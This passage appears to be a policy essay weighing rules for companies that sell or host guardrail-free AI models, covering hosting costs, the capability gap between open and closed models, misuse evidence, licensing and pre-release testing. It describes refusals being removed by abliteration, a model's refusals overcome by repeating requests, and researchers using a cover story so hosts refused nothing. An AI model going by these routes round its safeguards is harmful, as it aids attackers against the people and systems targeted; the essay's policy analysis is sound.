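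The main objection to new rules is that free copies are available. A rule on sellers binds law-abiding companies and their customers. A criminal can switch to an anonymous download, but a bank's security team can't easily do so because it needs a supplier with a contract and an invoice. The rule might slow defenders more than attackers. Abliteration.ai's co-founder, Devon, makes a related argument in SC World's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, saying the company wants defenders to "move as fast as possible" by modelling what attackers do.

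Tighter control of private sales could reduce harm even if guardrail-free models are publicly available, for three reasons. A hosted service saves its customers from needing expensive hardware and the skill to run it. A government can fine or close a company, but it can't do anything comparable to a downloadable file. And a private model might be more capable than any public one.

### What does hosting save an attacker?

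GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, they take up about 753 gigabytes, far more than a home computer can handle. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe estimated that an attacker could run GLM-5.2 privately on eight Nvidia H200 processors. GLM-5.3 has the same architecture, so it should run on the same machine.

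If each processor rents for $3 an hour (an illustrative price), eight cost $24 an hour, or $1,152 for two days. The UK's AISI lets a model use up to 100 million tokens in one of its long simulated attacks. At Abliteration.ai's list prices for its version of GLM-5.3, that many tokens cost between $300 and $500.

The hosted service is therefore cheaper for a single attack, but a ransomware gang could easily afford either. Hosting mainly saves the gang the trouble of finding a good edited copy and getting it to run across eight processors. This probably matters most to less skilled attackers.

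Attackers can pay even less if they use an ordinary open-weight model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a 100-million-token attack costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused one of AISI's shorter hacking tasks, but the testers overcame this by repeating the request a few times.

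An experiment by the research group Epoch AI suggests that some attackers don't need a guardrail-free model. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 attacked Firefox using security fixes that Mozilla, the browser's maker, had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked backwards from each fix to the flaw, then built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

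Getting to that point cost much more. The team spent over $100,000 on the Firefox research, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment, and about the same on Google Chrome without success. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed.

The companies that hosted GLM-5.3 for the team, including Z.ai, refused none of its requests, and no request triggered a safeguard. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise, but they say their actions were otherwise indistinguishable from a real attacker's. A law that covered only sellers of abliterated models would have made no difference here.

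Saxe argues that many attackers were discouraged from using closed models because the provider logged their methods and targets. He doesn't measure the effect, but it is plausible, because a log can expose months of earlier work. A host that keeps no records gives an attacker much of the privacy of running a model on their own machine, without the bother of doing so. Requiring hosts to keep some records might therefore prevent more harm than requiring them to restore refusals.

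### How close are free models to the best closed ones?

In July 2026 the answer looked fairly reassuring. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared Moonshot's Kimi K3, just before its open release, with the leading American models. One test simulated an attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two most reliable closed models finished in six and seven.

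The gap was wider for exploits. On ExploitBench, the leading models gained full control of the target in an average of 20 out of 41 cases, and Kimi K3 did so in none. But its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. Because it completed one attack on a simulated network, the testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended companies without human help once someone had given it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders watching it, so a real one could be harder to attack.

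*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cited these results as a sign that the threat from open models may be overstated. But the results were soon out of date, because GLM-5.3 came out the next month and completed some exploits of the same kind in Anthropic's tests. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it also completed 3 of the testing firm Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model.

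Estimates of the remaining gap vary with the tests used. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's figure.

| Open-weight model | Tester | How much earlier comparable closed models came out |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
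| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, combined measure | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry, combined measure | 6 to 7 months |

A lead of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's two Astra models, with their cyber safeguards off, broke in on every completed run, while its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GLM-5.3 scored well below GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own tests, so it would probably fail to break in too.

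A private seller with stolen Astra weights would therefore be offering a model that nobody can download. A seller could also get such a model without theft. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, and the ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. A well-funded company could in principle fine-tune GLM-5.3 further, keep the result private and sell it to a few customers. Z.ai is a large developer with a lot of computing power, and the sellers with public price lists don't appear to have done any fine-tuning on this scale. But a defence contractor might, and the public would have little chance of finding out.

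### How much misuse has there been?

The public evidence doesn't show that guardrail-free models have caused a large increase in serious attacks. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, the security analyst Adrian Sanabria (2026) writes that attackers use AI to improve phishing messages, clone websites and carry out parts of some break-ins, but he hadn't seen a rise in attacks on previously unknown flaws. His best guess is that attackers don't need new flaws because so many organisations leave old ones unfixed.

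Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the security company Dream found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government in August used open-source AI agents. This finding doesn't establish that the attackers used a guardrail-free model, or that they bought one.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned the same month that open models with near-leading hacking skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". But in early October the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that little had visibly changed more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights. He also argued that even an open release of Claude Mythos in April would have been an acceleration, not a "step change in risk".

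A wave of critical software flaws that people called "Black October" followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) mostly stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it and isn't a security expert. He also points out that finding an exploit is only one stage of an attack. In the Firefox case, a criminal would still need to get people to visit the web page.

Lambert's conclusion seems reasonable for now, but the evidence for it is weak. It covers only a few months, and attacks that used a hosted guardrail-free model could easily have gone unidentified.

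### When is the marginal risk small, and when is it large?

The harm a private sale adds depends on how many malicious customers could find an equally good substitute, and on how much less damage the rest would do without the sale.

Suppose a seller has 100 malicious customers who each do the same amount of harm, and a new rule cuts all of them off. If 90 switch to an equivalent free model and the other 10 do half as much damage as before, the rule prevents 5% of the harm. If the product has no free equivalent, so that only 20 find a substitute and the other 80 do half as much damage, the rule prevents 40%. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured how many attackers switch. They also ignore the time it takes to switch, which could give defenders a few useful days.

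| | Smaller marginal risk | Larger marginal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | Anyone can download it | Stolen or otherwise unavailable |
| What the seller adds | Removes the refusals | Trains the model on a private collection of exploits |
| Hardware | The customer could run it anyway | The customer couldn't run it without a host |
| Records | The host logs use and acts on complaints | The host keeps nothing, or delivers the weights |
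| Customers' skill | Experts who could do the work themselves | Novices who couldn't |

Abliteration.ai's version of GLM-5.3 belongs mostly in the left-hand column. The main exceptions are zero retention and the hardware Abliteration.ai provides to people who couldn't manage their own.

The harm government buyers can do depends heavily on powers that other customers lack. A police force that uses a model to identify protest organisers can also arrest them. Restricting sellers would barely slow it down, because it could download a free model instead. The abuse would be just as serious with a free model, so the remedy has to be a rule on the agency's own conduct.

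### Who wants what?

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, the best-known critic of the commercial trade, objects to the lack of regulation. In the post quoted by Gizmodo, he also complains that American technology is "actively enabling the development and operation of these models". This is a good point about hosting, because the United States has more control over companies that run models on American servers than over files published in China. But his alarm about "dangerous capabilities" applies just as much to the free copies, which would still exist if American sellers were controlled.

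Andrew Ng, who defended open models after the Hugging Face break-in, thinks closed developers are exaggerating the danger so that governments will hamper their competitors. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, he compares a model to a hammer, which does good or harm depending mainly on who uses it. He would put more effort into responsible use than into making the tool safe. Ng doesn't propose customer checks, but his argument is compatible with them, since they address how a model is used without changing the model itself.

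Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, has long defended open models too. His company hosts them, so it has a commercial interest, but it also needed one in an emergency in July. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports that the case raised fears that American guardrails would drive customers to Chinese developers. Hugging Face ran an ordinary copy of GLM-5.2 itself, so a rule on hosts of guardrail-free models wouldn't have hurt its response, but a rule that made every open-weight model hard to get would have.

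Tech Against Terrorism, which works to stop terrorists from exploiting technology, takes a middle position. It supports publishing weights but wants companies that run models for others to make proportionate checks on customers who use guardrail-free copies at scale. It also wants developers to try removing their own guardrails before an open release and to publish the results.

### Customer checks for hosts

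Vetting customers would stop some careless criminals but not a competent front company, and stricter vetting would turn away more honest customers. Vetting would also give the seller a record of each customer's name, which police could request when they find an access key on an attacker's seized computer.

The burden of the rule depends on which hosts and customers it covers. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Fireworks, one host of open models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. Full identity checks on every user of such a service would burden a huge number of ordinary developers to find a few attackers.

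A spending threshold wouldn't narrow the rule well, because a few hundred dollars buys enough text for a long attack, and many small software companies spend more than that. Limiting the rule to guardrail-free models would be more practical, though it would miss attackers who give an unmodified model a cover story, as Epoch's researchers did.

A better check would depend on what a customer does. A host could let anyone use a model for writing or programming, but ask for identification and proof of permission when automated screening finds repeated attempts to break into systems. This would put most of the burden on penetration testers, who can show their contracts. It would also end strict zero retention for those customers.

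### Licensing of sellers

Licensing would let a government inspect sellers, set conditions and shut down any seller that broke them. But requiring a licence from everyone who removes refusals from a model would be poorly targeted. More than a thousand people and groups have published such models on Hugging Face, mostly for free, and many are outside any one country's jurisdiction. Saxe expected criminals to build their own market in hosted open models, and services like Luciferus already fit that description. Licensing American sellers might lead some customers to use those services instead.

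A licence makes more sense for a company whose model is clearly better at hacking than the best free model. Few companies would meet that description, and their products would carry most of the marginal risk. The licence could limit which employees can copy the weights, and similar limits might have helped at Trenchant. The regulator would need to test the models. The computing for a simulated attack can cost less than $100, though experts' time would cost more.

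The threshold would need frequent revision. If free models catch up in four to seven months, a product that needs a licence in January may be matched by free models by August, and the seller should then be able to drop the licence. A licence also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Israel licensed NSO's exports, and customers still abused Pegasus. Contractors working only for their own government might also be exempt, which would leave some of the most capable private models outside the licensing rules.

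### Incident reporting and disclosure of government contracts

A duty to report serious misuse could supply the evidence that is missing from this debate, though it wouldn't stop an attack. Hosts could report accounts they had closed for attempted break-ins, and police and security firms could report which models they found on attackers' machines. After a year or two, these reports should make it clearer whether attackers pay for hosted guardrail-free models or mostly use free ones.

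An incident-reporting rule would place a modest burden on sellers if it covered only serious cases and the reports were short. But a seller that kept no records of customers' use would have little to report, and a seller that expected bad publicity might avoid looking for incidents. Reports from investigators would therefore probably be more useful than reports from sellers.

Requiring disclosure of government contracts would address abuse by states but do nothing about criminals, and its burden would fall on agencies and their suppliers. The rule should also cover models that an agency downloads or edits itself, because an agency could otherwise avoid disclosure by removing the refusals in-house.

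### Testing before open release

Testing open models before release is the only one of these proposals that could change what attackers get for free. Some developers have started doing it voluntarily. Z.ai, for example, delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a more detailed policy that DeepSeek published on 3 December 2026. The company will compare each new model with the strongest open model and the leading closed ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

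| DeepSeek's rating | How the model compares in an area of risk | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open model | Standard procedure |
| L2 | At least as strong as the best open model, but short of leading closed ones | Risk reduction, testing without guardrails and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | As strong as leading closed models, or stronger | Analysis showing a safety margin below critical thresholds, plus the committee's approval |

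A release rule based on marginal risk gives the lightest review to models weaker than those people can already download, because they add little risk. But this lets the least careful developer set the standard for the others. Once one company publishes a dangerous model, every slightly weaker model counts as low risk.

DeepSeek's test may also be too weak. ChinaTechNews describes it as removing the filters on the company's servers, which would leave the trained refusals in place. An abliterated copy could help an attacker considerably more than the version DeepSeek tested. OpenAI went further before releasing gpt-oss and fine-tuned the model to carry out malicious tasks. It concluded that the result wasn't substantially more dangerous than existing models. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call this kind of comparison a moving target and object that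 no outsider oversaw OpenAI's test.

Özcan and colleagues suggest that developers might eventually give the weights of some advanced models only to verified users for approved purposes. Hospitals or security firms could still use the models privately, but any recipient could leak the weights, as happened with LLaMA.

A test that delays or blocks a release also burdens defenders, who may have to send confidential data to a hosted service or use an older model. According to Axios, Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws. Even Anthropic's Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's skills can help people secure their systems. Testers should count these benefits as well as the harm.

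No single country can impose such testing on everyone. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) notes that most capable open-weight models are Chinese and wants the United States to make safer ones a national priority. Safer American models would give defenders another choice, but attackers could keep using the Chinese ones. China's policy is also unsettled. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that President Xi Jinping praised open source in July but also called for AI to stay secure and controllable.

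If testing kept the most dangerous models from open release, private sales would matter more. Free models would fall further behind, and a seller with a stronger model could offer attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere. Governments that want stricter rules for open releases should therefore prepare rules for private sellers at the same time, even though those rules would do little about the products on sale now.
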